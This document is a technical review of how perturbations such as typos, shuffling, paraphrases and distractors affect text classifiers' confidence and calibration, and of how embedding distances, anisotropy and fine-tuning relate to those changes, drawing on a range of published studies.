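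- They replaced 25% of the words with their nearest neighbours among GloVe vectors, which turned "microscopic conservative forces" into "insects conservative troops".
- They paraphrased the sentences automatically.

Human readers could not tell the character edits from the originals. They judged that the meaning survived in 83% of the paraphrased paragraphs and 65% of those with word replacements. With ordinary training, the character edits caused the most errors and the most uncertainty, which the researchers measured by how widely a model spread its probability over possible start and end words. They think this happens because a swapped character turns a familiar word into an unknown one. Once the models had trained on perturbed paragraphs, word replacements caused the largest number of confident errors.

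It is tempting to call the reaction to the character edits underconfidence, since the text still meant the same thing. But the models also made more mistakes, so some loss of confidence was appropriate. What matters is how the two changes compare. If *g* is average confidence minus accuracy on the original texts, the same difference after the edit is

$$g' = g + \Delta\mathrm{confidence} - \Delta\mathrm{accuracy}$$

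and the model is underconfident on the edited texts only if $g'$ is negative. A model that starts out overconfident has a lot of slack. The RoBERTa model for MNLI began 11 points overconfident. If typos took 5 points off its accuracy, its average confidence would have to drop by more than 16 points before it became underconfident. Wu and colleagues report errors and confidence but not this comparison, so their results can't show that the character edits made the models underconfident.

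### Typos, accents and close decisions

*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that adds typing errors to questions from seven French datasets, including product reviews, NLI and mathematics. The errors are missing apostrophes, missing accents, and letters replaced by a neighbour on a French keyboard. Each question has a lightly edited version and a heavily edited one, which keeps the first version's errors and adds more. In the heavily edited version, about 10% of the words contain an error, or 5% when the errors are missing apostrophes. Two language models screened all 4,200 sets of three versions, and human reviewers checked a sample and the doubtful cases, to confirm that the correct answers had not changed.

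The six models were generative models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers prompted them without fine-tuning them on the tasks, scored each answer code ("A", "B" and so on) as a continuation of the prompt, and turned the scores into probabilities with a softmax. The resulting confidence works much like a classifier's, but the models are a different kind from those Gupta's group tested.

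The table gives the results for the heavy edits on the 3,360 test questions. The temperature is the constant that best corrected each model's probabilities on separate, unedited questions. A value above 1 lowers confidence and a value below 1 raises it. The last column covers only the answers that went from correct to incorrect. It gives the share of them that came from the quarter of originally correct answers with the smallest gap in probability between the top two options.

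| Model | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in confidence (points) | Temperature | Harmful changes from the smallest-margin quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −1.79 | −1.03 | 1.15 | 86% |
| Qwen3-14B | −1.31 | −1.46 | 1.22 | 83% |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.68 | −1.41 | 0.82 | 94% |
| Gemma-3-4B | −1.34 | −1.10 | 2.03 | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | −1.16 | −0.81 | 1.89 | 85% |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.63 | −0.49 | 2.38 | 87% |

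Only Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B lost more confidence than accuracy. Qwen3-14B's temperature suggests that it was overconfident to begin with, so the extra loss brought its confidence slightly closer to its accuracy. Qwen3-32B already needed its confidence raised, so the edits probably made it slightly more underconfident. This is the study's closest case to typos causing underconfidence, but the effect was small. Its ECE rose from 3.8% to 4.6%, and none of the ECE changes in the study was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

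Individual answers changed more than average accuracy did. Gemma-3-4B gave a different answer to 11.5% of the heavily edited questions, but its accuracy fell by only 1.3 points, because many of the changes replaced a wrong answer with a right one or with another wrong one.

The harmful changes were heavily concentrated among answers with small margins. For Qwen3-32B, 74 of 79 came from the quarter of answers with the smallest margins, where roughly one in nine went wrong. Only five of the roughly 2,000 answers in the other three quarters went wrong. This is expected from the geometry of a classifier, because a small margin means the input is already close to a tie.

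Most of the small-margin answers stayed correct, so starting near a tie doesn't fully explain the errors. Yu and colleagues also measured how far the correct option's score fell relative to the highest-scoring wrong option. Over all the questions, heavy edits reduced this lead by 0.10 to 0.22 on average, depending on the model. Where a correct answer became incorrect, the average reduction was 0.87 to 3.81. Some of this difference is expected, because an answer can't change unless its lead disappears, and the overall average includes questions where the lead grew. Still, the errors seem to require both a small initial lead and an edit that affects the question unusually strongly.

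In two of the Gemma models, on the questions that the misspellings had spoiled, the correct option scored higher on average when the researchers deleted the edited words than when they misspelt them. Across all the questions, it scored higher with the misspelt words, so a misspelt word usually still carries some of its meaning.

Editing the questions can also change how accurate a model is at a given confidence. Among Qwen3-14B's predictions with confidence between 40% and 50%, average confidence was about 46% on both the original and the heavily edited questions, but accuracy was 51% on the originals and 34% on the edited ones. The model therefore went from 5 points underconfident to 12 points overconfident. This may be partly because the two groups contain different questions. Edits move some predictions into the range and others out of it, so a question that used to be easy can end up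 with the same confidence as one that was always hard. Between 80% and 100% confidence, the relation between confidence and accuracy hardly changed.

That stability helps explain why ordinary calibration worked well here. Temperatures fitted on unedited questions reduced the ECE on edited ones for all six models, from 16.6% to 3.1% for Gemma-3-27B on heavy edits. Temperature scaling relies on a given difference in scores meaning roughly the same accuracy on new inputs as on old ones. This is still mostly true after a few typos, but not after a sentence has been shuffled into nonsense.

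### Correcting confidence with the stability of answers

If answers that change under small edits are more often wrong, one can perturb an input and use the result to adjust the confidence. *CaliDist* (Jawad and Caragea, 2026) does this with distractors, which are additions designed to pull the model towards a different answer. Some are claims ("Wikipedia claims the answer is ..."), some are questions about whether another answer might be right, and some are false cues inserted into the text itself. With three labels, the basic version runs the model on the original input and then on two distracted ones, each promoting one of the labels the model did not choose.

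The method combines two quantities. Prediction instability μ adds up the confidence of every distracted answer that differs from the original and divides the total by the number of distractors. Confidence instability δ is the absolute difference between the original confidence and the average confidence under distraction. The reliability score is then

$$\lambda = \frac{1-\mu}{\delta+\epsilon}$$

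where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The method rescales λ to between 0 and 10, converts it into a factor between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped curve fitted on 200 labelled examples, and multiplies the original confidence by this factor.

In tests on seven datasets, with assertions as distractors, the average ECE fell from 26.3% to 3.8% for Qwen3-8B and from 15.2% to 4.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. Part of this improvement is not specific to the distractors, because both models were overconfident and any method that lowers confidence by about the right amount will improve the ECE. Temperature scaling reduced Qwen3-8B's ECE only to 24.1%, which is suspiciously weak for a baseline, because a high enough temperature can bring average confidence down to accuracy as long as accuracy is above chance.

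AUROC, here the probability that a correct answer has higher confidence than an incorrect one, is better evidence. On the four datasets where Jawad and Caragea report it, Qwen3-8B's AUROC rose by 4 to 10 points, for example from 60.6% to 70.7% on classifying Yahoo questions by topic. Lowering every confidence by the same factor would not change AUROC, so the increase shows that stability under distraction contains information about which answers are wrong.

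The formula has an odd defect, however. Suppose the original confidence is 0.95 and there are two distractors.

| Response to the two distractors | μ | δ | λ before rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same label both times, at 0.93 and 0.95 | 0 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Same label at 0.90, different label at 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 6 |
| Different label both times, at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 500 million |

The last model changed its answer after both distractors but has by far the highest reliability score, because its confidence never changed and the formula divides by ε (taken here as $10^{-10}$, the paper's example). The paper claims that reliability falls towards zero as prediction instability approaches 1, whatever happens to the confidence, but this is false when δ is small enough. Confidence should rarely stay exactly the same when it comes from token probabilities, though this is more likely when a model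 states its confidence as a round number. With stated confidence, the method did little to improve GPT-4o mini's calibration, and the average ECE went from 11.9% to 12.2% with assertions. This flaw in the formula may have contributed, though the paper doesn't test this.

CaliDist also can't correct underconfidence, because its factor is always below 1. It would be no help for Qwen3-32B on the French questions.

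Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, use paraphrases instead of distractors. For questions with free-text answers, they estimate a model's uncertainty from how much its answers vary when it is asked repeatedly. They spread a fixed total number of answers over several wordings of the question, turn the answers into vectors, and add up the variance in every dimension. This total is exactly the variance between wordings plus the average variance within each wording, so they can measure how much of the uncertainty comes from the phrasing.

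They tested this on 1,000 questions from each of two trivia-style datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They use "calibration" to mean AUROC for telling correct answers from incorrect ones, so their results show how well confidence ranks answers, not whether a confidence of 0.8 means 80% accuracy. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, twelve answers to one wording gave an AUROC of 83.5%, while three answers to each of four wordings gave 87.4%. Six answers, one to each of six wordings, gave 84.9%, still slightly better than twelve answers to one wording. Raising the sampling temperature to make the answers more varied also improved the AUROC but, unlike paraphrasing, made the answers less accurate.

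The benefit of using several wordings depended on how the model had been trained. With twelve answers per TriviaQA question, using six wordings instead of one raised the AUROC from 79.2% to 83.6% for Llama 2's chat version, but only from 87.5% to 88.1% for the base version. Cox and colleagues suggest that training a base model for chat makes it more sensitive to exact wording.

Both methods treat a stable answer as a sign of reliability. That is reasonable for paraphrases, which shouldn't change the answer, and for distractors, which a good model should ignore. It would be wrong for the shuffled sentences, where keeping the same answer was the error. Neither study tested inputs that have no right answer. A model that keeps its label on a shuffled sentence may well keep it again after further perturbation, and a stability check would then rate those predictions reliable when it should flag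 them.

### Movement that the confidence does not record

For a two-class model with a linear last layer, the confidences for two sentences determine the ratio of their vectors' distances from the decision boundary, measured in the space that this layer reads. Alphabetical sorting lowered the confidence for the by-the-numbers sentence from 99.96% to 99.92%. The score difference therefore fell from about 7.8 to 7.1, which put the vector about 9% closer to the boundary. In another example from Gupta and colleagues, the edit turned "How do I find out what operating system I have?" into "out out i find out what out out i find?" The model's confidence that this was a paraphrase of the unedited question in the pair rose from 99.53% to 99.98%. That increase of less than half a percentage point corresponds to a vector about 1.6 times as far from the boundary as before.

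But movement parallel to the boundary doesn't change the confidence, so the sorted sentence's vector may be close to the original's or far from it. If the vector barely moved, the encoder has discarded most of the difference between a film review and an alphabetical list, and a score computed from the vector is unlikely to tell them apart. If it moved far along the boundary, the vector still contains that information, and a measure of distance could detect it.

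The model trained on shuffled sentences still learned sentiment, so the task requires little knowledge of word order. This makes the first possibility more plausible, but it doesn't show that an encoder trained on ordinary sentences represents the original and shuffled versions the same way.

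## Cosine distance between original and perturbed sentences

Recording each sentence's vector and the model's confidence, before and after an edit, would show whether larger cosine distances between the two vectors go with larger changes in confidence. It would also show whether shuffling a sentence leaves its vector in place or moves it far along the decision boundary.

### The paired measurement

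A complete version of the experiment has five steps:

1. Pair each test sentence with its edited version, and note whether the original label still holds.
2. Run both versions through the fine-tuned model and extract the vector that the final linear layer reads. This is the [CLS] vector if the head has one layer, and the output of the tanh if it has an extra one. Vectors from earlier layers can show where in the network a difference appears, but their relation to the confidence is indirect.
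3. Compute the cosine distance for each pair, and record both vectors' lengths.
4. Compute the same distance for pairs of unrelated sentences and for sentences paired with their paraphrases.
5. Plot the distance for each edited pair against the change in the probability of the original label.

The distances for unrelated sentences and paraphrases provide a scale for judging the perturbations. Suppose typos move vectors by 0.03 on average. That is a small shift if unrelated sentences are 0.60 apart, but if they are only 0.04 apart, a typo moves the vector nearly as far as replacing the whole sentence. In a fine-tuned classifier, unrelated sentences with the same label may be much closer together than those with different labels, so it helps to report the two averages separately.

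The plot should use the probability of the original label, because the confidence can be 0.98 for "negative" before an edit and 0.98 for "positive" after it. Plotting the score difference is also useful, because it keeps changing where the confidence is nearly flat. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports that, in models that take both images and text, adding noise to the images shrank the margins even when the predictions stayed the same.

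A limited search found no study that reports both cosine distance and confidence for the same sentence pairs in a fine-tuned classifier, although one may exist. The available studies each cover part of this experiment, and most use pre-trained encoders.

### Vectors in a narrow cone

If vectors were spread evenly in all directions, the average cosine between two random ones would be about zero. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) found that the word vectors of pre-trained BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo lie in a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy. In the small GPT-2 model, the average cosine between random words was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. Some claim that the vectors of larger models are much more evenly spread.

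Ethayarajh subtracts the average similarity between random words from every similarity, because the raw values can be misleading. If random words have an average cosine of 0.99, a cosine of 0.95 between two uses of the same word looks high, but the two uses are less alike than random words are on average.

Averaging token vectors into a sentence vector should make the crowding worse. Suppose each token's vector is the sum of a part shared by all tokens and an independent part of the same length. The cosine between two random tokens is then about 0.5. In an average of 20 tokens, the shared part stays the same while the independent parts mostly cancel, so the cosine between two sentence vectors rises to 1/(1 + 1/20), or about 0.95. Tokens in a real sentence are not independent, so the actual effect is probably smaller.

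A fixed cutoff for "similar" does not transfer between encoders. *NLP Verification* (2024) reports the share of edited sentences whose cosine similarity to the original exceeds 0.6. For one set of character edits, the share was 87.8% with a 22-million-parameter Sentence-BERT encoder and 98.1% with a 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-based one. For rewrites by Vicuna, a generative model, the shares were 67.0% and 79.2%. The larger encoder may be less sensitive to these edits, or all its vectors may be closer together. Measuring the distances between unrelated sentences in each encoder would help to distinguish these two explanations.

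### A few dominant dimensions

The cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, $u_i v_i / (\lVert u\rVert\lVert v\rVert)$, so one can calculate how much each dimension contributes. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) did this for 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In the later layers of four pre-trained models, one to five of the 768 dimensions dominated the cosine. The last two columns of the table show how much of the variation in cosine between pairs the remaining dimensions could explain after the largest contributors were removed.

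| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the largest dimension | Variation explained without the top one | Variation explained without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 5% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 12% | 15% |

Removing a single dimension from layer 11 of BERT therefore almost completely changes which pairs of tokens count as similar.

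The dominant dimensions respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, tokens in the first position had an average pairwise cosine similarity above 0.99. RoBERTa's sentence vector comes from that position, so before fine-tuning, even unrelated sentences could have a cosine distance near zero in those layers. If the sentence vector is instead an average over tokens, removing a full stop could change the distance disproportionately.

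Timkey and van Schijndel also set each dimension to zero and measured how much the model's word predictions changed. The dimensions that dominated the cosine differed from those that most affected the predictions, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT's last layer. Cosine distance can therefore mostly reflect dimensions that barely affect the model's predictions.

For example, the vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine distance of only 0.0002, but a classifier that uses only the second number, with its boundary at zero, puts them in different classes. Subtracting the shared 100 from the first number of each vector raises their cosine distance to 2, the maximum.

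### Correcting the measure

There are three common corrections:

- Centring subtracts the average vector of a reference set, which removes the shared part.
- Standardising also divides each number by its standard deviation, so that dimensions with large variation no longer dominate.
- Whitening removes the correlations between dimensions as well and makes the variance equal in every direction.

The reference set should be in-distribution text, and the same correction should apply to original and edited sentences. Centring the two groups separately would remove any shift that the edits have in common.

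Timkey and van Schijndel tested centring and standardising, but not whitening, on 4,577 pairs of words that people had rated for similarity. Standardising worked best, improving agreement with the ratings in almost every layer of all four models. Centring usually helped but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions also varied a lot. Comparing the ranks of the numbers instead of their values also helped, but usually less than standardising. These tests show that the corrected measure tracks word meanings better, but not that it better predicts changes in a classifier's confidence.

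For a fine-tuned model, standardising could make the prediction worse. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) found that the outlier dimensions of pre-trained models persist through fine-tuning and, in some models, contain enough information to separate the classes. If fine-tuning has pushed the classes far apart along one dimension, that dimension has a large standard deviation, so standardising shrinks the movements that change the label. It is therefore better to report both corrected and uncorrected distances.

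None of these corrections makes cosine distance sensitive to length, but recording the lengths fills the gap. For vectors *u* and *v* with cosine distance *d*, the squared length of the displacement is

$$\lVert u-v\rVert^2 = (\lVert u\rVert-\lVert v\rVert)^2 + 2\,\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert\,d$$

The first term is the change in length and the second comes from the change in direction.

### Movement along the normal and across it

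Even a perfectly measured displacement doesn't determine the change in confidence, because the head reads only part of it. Call the displacement Δ, and let $\hat n$ be the normal $w_i - w_j$ scaled to length one. The displacement splits into a part along the normal and a remainder at right angles to it:

$$\Delta = (\Delta\cdot\hat n)\,\hat n + \Delta_\perp$$

The first part changes the score difference by $\lVert w_i-w_j\rVert\,(\Delta\cdot\hat n)$, and the remainder $\Delta_\perp$ leaves it unchanged.

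By Pythagoras' theorem, a vector's squared length is the sum of its squared components along 768 perpendicular directions, so each direction accounts for 1/768 of the squared length on average. The component along a random direction is therefore typically about 1/√768 of the vector's length, or 3.6%.

Suppose the by-the-numbers sentence has a vector of length 28 and a score difference of 7.8, and the boundary has a normal of length 1 and no bias. The table compares a random displacement of the vector with a much shorter one straight towards the boundary.

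| Displacement | Length | Cosine distance | Typical confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 28 | 0.29 | 99.89% to 99.98% |
| Straight to the boundary | 7.8 | 0.04 | 50% |

The random displacement produces seven times the cosine distance but leaves the confidence close to its original 99.96%. It also lengthens the vector. If a layer norm then brought the vector back to length 28, the score difference would fall to about 5.5, but the confidence would still be 99.6%.

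*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves that an edit cannot change a classifier's label if it shifts the list of scores by less than the margin divided by √2. The margin is the highest score minus the second highest. For a margin of 7.8, the smallest shift that could change the label is 5.5, with the highest score falling by 3.9 and the second highest rising by 3.9. The paper applies the result to images, but its proof makes no assumption about the classifier.

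### Why real displacements are not random

The 3.6% figure is a reference point, and there are good reasons to expect a larger share in a fine-tuned model. With two classes and a linear head, the direction in which training tries to move a sentence's vector, to make the correct label *i* more probable, is

$$-\frac{\partial(-\log p_i)}{\partial v} = (1-p_i)\,(w_i-w_j)$$

This is exactly the direction of the normal. The actual movements deviate from it because all sentences share the encoder's parameters, so the encoder can't move each vector independently. But fine-tuning repeatedly pushes sentences with different labels apart along the normal, so an edit that removes evidence for the label, such as deleting "won't", is likely to move the sentence's vector along it too.

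Fine-tuned vectors may also vary in far fewer than 768 directions, as they do in NLI models. If displacements were spread evenly over ten directions, and the normal lay in their span, the typical share of a displacement along the normal would be 1/√10, or about 32%.

Which part of an edit matters also depends on the task. In *On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models*, Neerudu, Oota and colleagues (2023) applied the same eight kinds of edit to models fine-tuned for different tasks. After word swaps, BERT kept 98% of its accuracy on SST-2, a sentiment task, but only 13% of its score on CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. The CoLA result partly reflects correct behaviour, since swapping words often makes a grammatical sentence ungrammatical. Still, word swaps evidently move many more vectors across the grammar model's decision boundary than across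 the sentiment model's. They recorded neither confidence nor the distance between the vectors of the original and edited sentences, so it is unknown how far the vectors moved.

### Distance and meaning

If cosine distance tracks meaning, paraphrases should move a sentence's vector less than edits that change what the sentence says. Research on synonym swaps gives this some support. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), people judged 400 word substitutions in context. They were more likely to accept a substitution when the original and edited sentences had a higher cosine similarity, computed with a separate sentence encoder.

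But some changes of meaning barely alter a sentence's embedding. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) measured the cosine similarity between original and edited captions in the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. In the last layer, the average similarity was 0.943 when the edit changed a colour and 0.992 when it changed a relation. The corresponding distances are 0.057 and 0.008, a sevenfold difference, although both edits change what the caption describes. CLIP isn't a fine-tuned classifier, but the result shows that a sentence's meaning can change even when the cosine distance is small.

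In *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile*, La Malfa, Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2023) define a representation as robust if every edited sentence lies within a set distance of its original. But they argue that distance between vectors doesn't show which linguistic features an edit has affected. Their main test instead measures how much worse probes perform after an edit. Probes are small models that predict a sentence's grammatical structure from its word vectors.

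They replaced up to three words with synonyms meant to keep the grammar intact, with words predicted by GPT-2, or with random words. To check the edits, they compared the grammatical trees of the original and edited sentences, using pairs of unrelated sentences as a reference. The synonym edits barely changed the trees, but the probes still did much worse, in some cases little better than guessing. BERT's vectors were as fragile as those of older models that give each word one fixed vector.

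The edits preserved meaning less well than grammar. One changed "A windpipe cell already knows it's a windpipe cell" to "A trachea cubicle already knows it's a windpipe cubicle", which has the same parse tree but makes no sense. So the experiment is good evidence that the grammatical information is fragile, but weaker evidence about how vectors respond to edits that preserve meaning.

### Removing words, removing sentences and shuffling

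In *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020) shortened 10,000 Wikipedia passages by removing either one random sentence or the same number of words scattered through the passage. They then measured the Wasserstein distance between BERT's [CLS] vectors for the original and shortened texts. This is the smallest average distance that the vectors in one group would have to move to reproduce the other group. The distance was 8.6 when scattered words were removed and 4.1 when whole sentences were removed.

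Matching each passage with its own shortened version is one possible matching, so the average distance between paired vectors must be at least 8.6 and 4.1 respectively. Removing scattered words doesn't necessarily move individual vectors further than removing a sentence does. Removing a sentence could move each vector a long way and still leave the group where it was, if the shortened passages resembled other ordinary passages.

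In a second test, Rychener and colleagues trained classifiers to tell altered texts from originals by their vectors. The classifiers were much less accurate when one sentence was missing than when five words were, and their accuracy after sentence removal was close to chance for every encoder except RoBERTa. Both results suggest that deleting scattered words takes text further out of distribution than deleting a sentence does, but neither experiment measured how confident a downstream classifier was about the altered texts.

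*SenTest* (2023) gives direct evidence that the vectors of shuffled and ordinary sentences can differ even when a task hardly uses the difference. It mixed equal numbers of both, computed their vectors with Sentence-BERT encoders, and trained a small neural network to tell them apart. The network was 90% accurate, and a simple nearest-neighbour method reached 80%. But shuffling had relatively little effect on the results of classifiers that used the same kind of vectors for ordinary tasks.

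This is consistent with the vectors moving mostly along the task's decision boundary. The researchers suggest that the task classifier can't use the information about word order, though it may not need it. The result makes it more plausible that shuffling also moved the vectors in Gupta and colleagues' experiment, but fine-tuning the whole encoder for sentiment could remove information that a general-purpose sentence encoder keeps.

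### Unfamiliar and adversarial texts compared

The closest study to the full experiment is Chiang and Lee's *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification* (2022). They used BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on SST-2, IMDB (longer film reviews), or AG-News (news articles sorted into four topics). For each model, they compared test texts from the fine-tuning dataset, texts from other datasets, and adversarial texts, usually 500 of each. Four attacks generated the adversarial texts by replacing words with synonyms, one at a time, to change the model's prediction.

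The input-level score was the cosine between a text's token frequencies, with rare tokens weighted more heavily, and the average for the training texts. The hidden-level score used a Gaussian fitted to each class's training vectors in every layer, and measured how well a new vector fitted the nearest class. This is closely related to whitening, because it accounts for how much the training vectors vary in each direction. The output-level score was the model's confidence.

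| Measurement | Texts from other datasets | Adversarial texts |
|---|---|---|
| Words used | Usually less similar to the training texts, but not always | About as similar as familiar texts |
| Vectors in early layers | Clearly different from the first layer on | Almost indistinguishable from familiar texts |
| Vectors in the last layers | Still different, or closer to familiar texts than before | Different from about layer 10 on |
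| Confidence | High or low, depending on the datasets | Often low, but spread over the whole range |

Word similarity was an unreliable way to detect out-of-distribution texts. IMDB reviews could be closer to the average AG-News training article than AG-News's own test articles were. The vectors were much better, and for texts from other datasets layer 2 worked best, with an AUROC of about 85% even in the worst case. Confidence detected adversarial texts well, with AUROCs between 75% and 98%, but was unreliable for texts from other datasets. For example, the AG-News model's confidence was quite high on film reviews from SST-2.

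The texts whose early-layer vectors differed most from the originals sometimes received high confidence, while texts whose vectors looked almost normal until layer 10 often received low confidence. A plot of distance against change in confidence could therefore slope up or down, depending on the layer and how the texts were produced.

Confidence on adversarial texts is low partly because of how the attacks work. They search for substitutions that change the prediction, and a search that stops at the first success will tend to leave the vector just past the decision boundary, where confidence is low. The attacks also favour edits with a large component along the normal to the boundary, so the displacements are far from random. Ordinary typos and synonym swaps are not selected this way and could behave quite differently.

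Chiang and Lee also did not measure the distance between each original sentence and its perturbed version. The familiar texts in their comparison included none of the adversarial texts' originals, and only the input-level measure was a cosine. Their study shows how groups of texts differ, but not how far each edit moved its sentence or how that movement affected the model's confidence.

### A conjecture about small nudges

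An untested conjecture is that unfamiliar inputs can be recognised by how little their vectors change under a small perturbation. The reasoning is that training gives more of the vector space to distinctions useful for the task and compresses the rest. A ReLU, for example, erases all differences between negative numbers. If the network compresses unfamiliar regions of input most, the same perturbation should change the cosine less there than near the training data.

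But a good classifier should also compress many differences between familiar inputs. For example, a sentiment model should give nearly the same vector to a review with and without a typo. A small cosine distance could therefore mean that the model has correctly learned to ignore a difference, or that it has never learned to represent it. CLIP's vectors barely change when the relations in a caption change. This may be an example of a difference the model never learned to represent, and nothing suggests that those captions were unusually far from its training data.

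A fair test would add nudges of equal size to the token vectors of familiar and unfamiliar sentences, then compare the resulting distances with the random-pair distance in each group, because the vectors of unfamiliar sentences may already be closer together. *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (2025) uses a related idea to estimate the confidence of generative models, nudging their hidden states and calculating 75 features for each token from the changes in vectors and probabilities. Since the method combines many features and nudges the hidden states instead of the input, it doesn't test whether the vectors of unfamiliar sentences move less.

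## Sentence vectors before and after fine-tuning

Most measurements of displacement come from pre-trained encoders, but the confidences this report examines come from fine-tuned classifiers. Comparing a model's vectors for the same text before and after fine-tuning helps connect the two, because it shows how task training rearranges the vectors passed to the classification head.

### Differently labelled examples move apart

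Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, fine-tuned five sizes of BERT, from 4.4 million to 110 million parameters, on five tasks. Four of the tasks concern words: identifying a word's part of speech, the grammatical relation between two words, a preposition's semantic role, and a preposition's semantic function. The fifth, TREC-50, sorts questions into 50 types and is the only one that uses the [CLS] vector.

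They examined the vectors with two probes. The first is a small neural network trained to predict the labels from frozen vectors. Its accuracy shows how easily a classifier can recover the labels. The second, DirectProbe, groups the vectors into clusters that each contain a single label and whose convex hulls (the smallest convex shapes that enclose them) don't overlap. The distance between two clusters is the width of the widest empty, flat-sided band that separates them.

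Before fine-tuning, the largest model's vectors for TREC-50 formed 162 clusters. Afterwards they formed 51, almost one per label, and the first probe's accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.4%. In the four word tasks, this model's vectors already formed one cluster per label, so a linear classifier could have separated the training examples without any change to the encoder. Fine-tuning still pushed the clusters apart. For preposition function, each of the 40 labels moved further from its nearest neighbour, by 5.29 on average. When Zhou and Srikumar fine-tuned the model on parts of speech instead, all 40 distances shrank, by 1.68 on average, because that task puts every preposition in the same class. Fine-tuning therefore seems to move examples apart when the task gives them different labels and closer together when it gives them the same label.

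Wider gaps between labels leave room for larger boundary distances, which produce higher confidence if the head's weights stay the same size.

Zhou and Srikumar compared the layouts by correlating the distances between all pairs of labels before fine-tuning with the distances after it. The correlation stayed above 0.5 even in the upper layers, and they conclude that fine-tuning largely preserves the original arrangement. "Largely" is a little strong, since at a correlation of 0.5 the old distances explain only a quarter of the variation in the new ones. The comparison also leaves out TREC-50, the one task with sentence vectors, because the method requires exactly one cluster per label.

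After fine-tuning, even text from the same source is arranged differently from the training examples. In one of the smaller models, fine-tuning lowered the correlation between label distances in the training and test sets from 0.82 to 0.44 for preposition function. This was also the only case where fine-tuning made the probe less accurate.

### Unfamiliar text changes less

In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) tested whether fine-tuning changes the vectors of unfamiliar text as much as those of familiar text. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, on the question-answering dataset SQuAD, and on grammatical parsing. For each comparison, they took 5,000 tokens, calculated the cosine similarity of every pair (about 12.5 million) in both the pre-trained and the fine-tuned model, and correlated the two sets of similarities. A correlation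 near 1 means that the tokens' relative similarities barely changed.

On Wikipedia sentences, fine-tuning mostly changed the upper layers. The MNLI model's second-to-last layer still had a correlation of 0.84 with the pre-trained model. The SQuAD model began to diverge after layer 7, and the parsing model around layer 4 or 5. On text from the fine-tuning task, the MNLI and SQuAD models differed much more from the pre-trained one.

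Wikipedia may be outside the fine-tuning data, but BERT was pre-trained on it, so the vectors of tweets or shuffled sentences might change more. The use of cosines is another weakness, because a single dimension dominates them in layer 11 of pre-trained BERT. A high correlation in that layer may mostly show that fine-tuning preserved this dimension.

Even if fine-tuning hardly changes the vector of a Wikipedia sentence, the model may still be confident about it. The head learned its boundaries from the vectors of in-distribution text, which moved a lot. Confidence is low near those boundaries, but the Wikipedia sentence's vector need not be near them.

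### From calibrated word predictions to overconfident labels

He et al. first measured the calibration of RoBERTa before fine-tuning. Because RoBERTa is pre-trained to fill in hidden words rather than to predict task labels, they hid 15%, 30% or 50% of the tokens in seven datasets and compared the model's confidence in its guesses with its accuracy.

| Text | ECE at 15% hidden | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
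| WikiText-103 (Wikipedia) | 3.9 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| SNLI (NLI) | 3.0 | 3.7 | 5.8 |
| MNLI (NLI) | 2.7 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| QQP (Quora questions) | 4.2 | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| TwitterPPDB (paired tweets) | 7.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 |
| SWAG (choosing a continuation) | 5.7 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| HellaSWAG (a harder version) | 3.2 | 3.4 | 4.8 |

Hiding half the tokens, compared with 15% in pre-training, visibly moved the sentence vectors in the plots but raised the expected calibration error (ECE) only modestly in percentage points. At least on this task, then, a model can stay reasonably well calibrated even when its sentence vectors move far.

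They then fine-tuned the model to detect paraphrases among the Quora questions and plotted the vectors again. Vectors from the same dataset had spread out, while those from different datasets had become hard to tell apart. On TwitterPPDB, which poses the same task with tweets, the ECE was 10.1, compared with 2.4 on Quora questions.

This is the model whose confidence on Wikipedia passages rose to nearly 100%. Throughout training, it was more confident on these passages than on the Quora questions, so stopping earlier would not have removed the problem. Temperature scaling would probably not have removed it either, since it keeps the inputs' ranking by confidence.

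He et al. suspect catastrophic forgetting, meaning that fine-tuning overwrites what the model learned in pre-training. The comparison so far can't establish this, because predicting hidden words and detecting paraphrases are different tasks. Even if the model is well calibrated on the first, a classifier built on the same features might not be well calibrated on the second.

### Does preserving the old features help?

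A better test is to fine-tune the model in ways that preserve more of its pre-trained features. He and colleagues tried several:

- Adapters, LoRA and prefix tuning freeze the encoder's original weights and train small additions to it. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, adds to a weight matrix the product of two much smaller matrices.
- Pre-trained weight decay penalises each weight for moving away from its original value.
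- Mixout randomly replaces weights with their original values during training.
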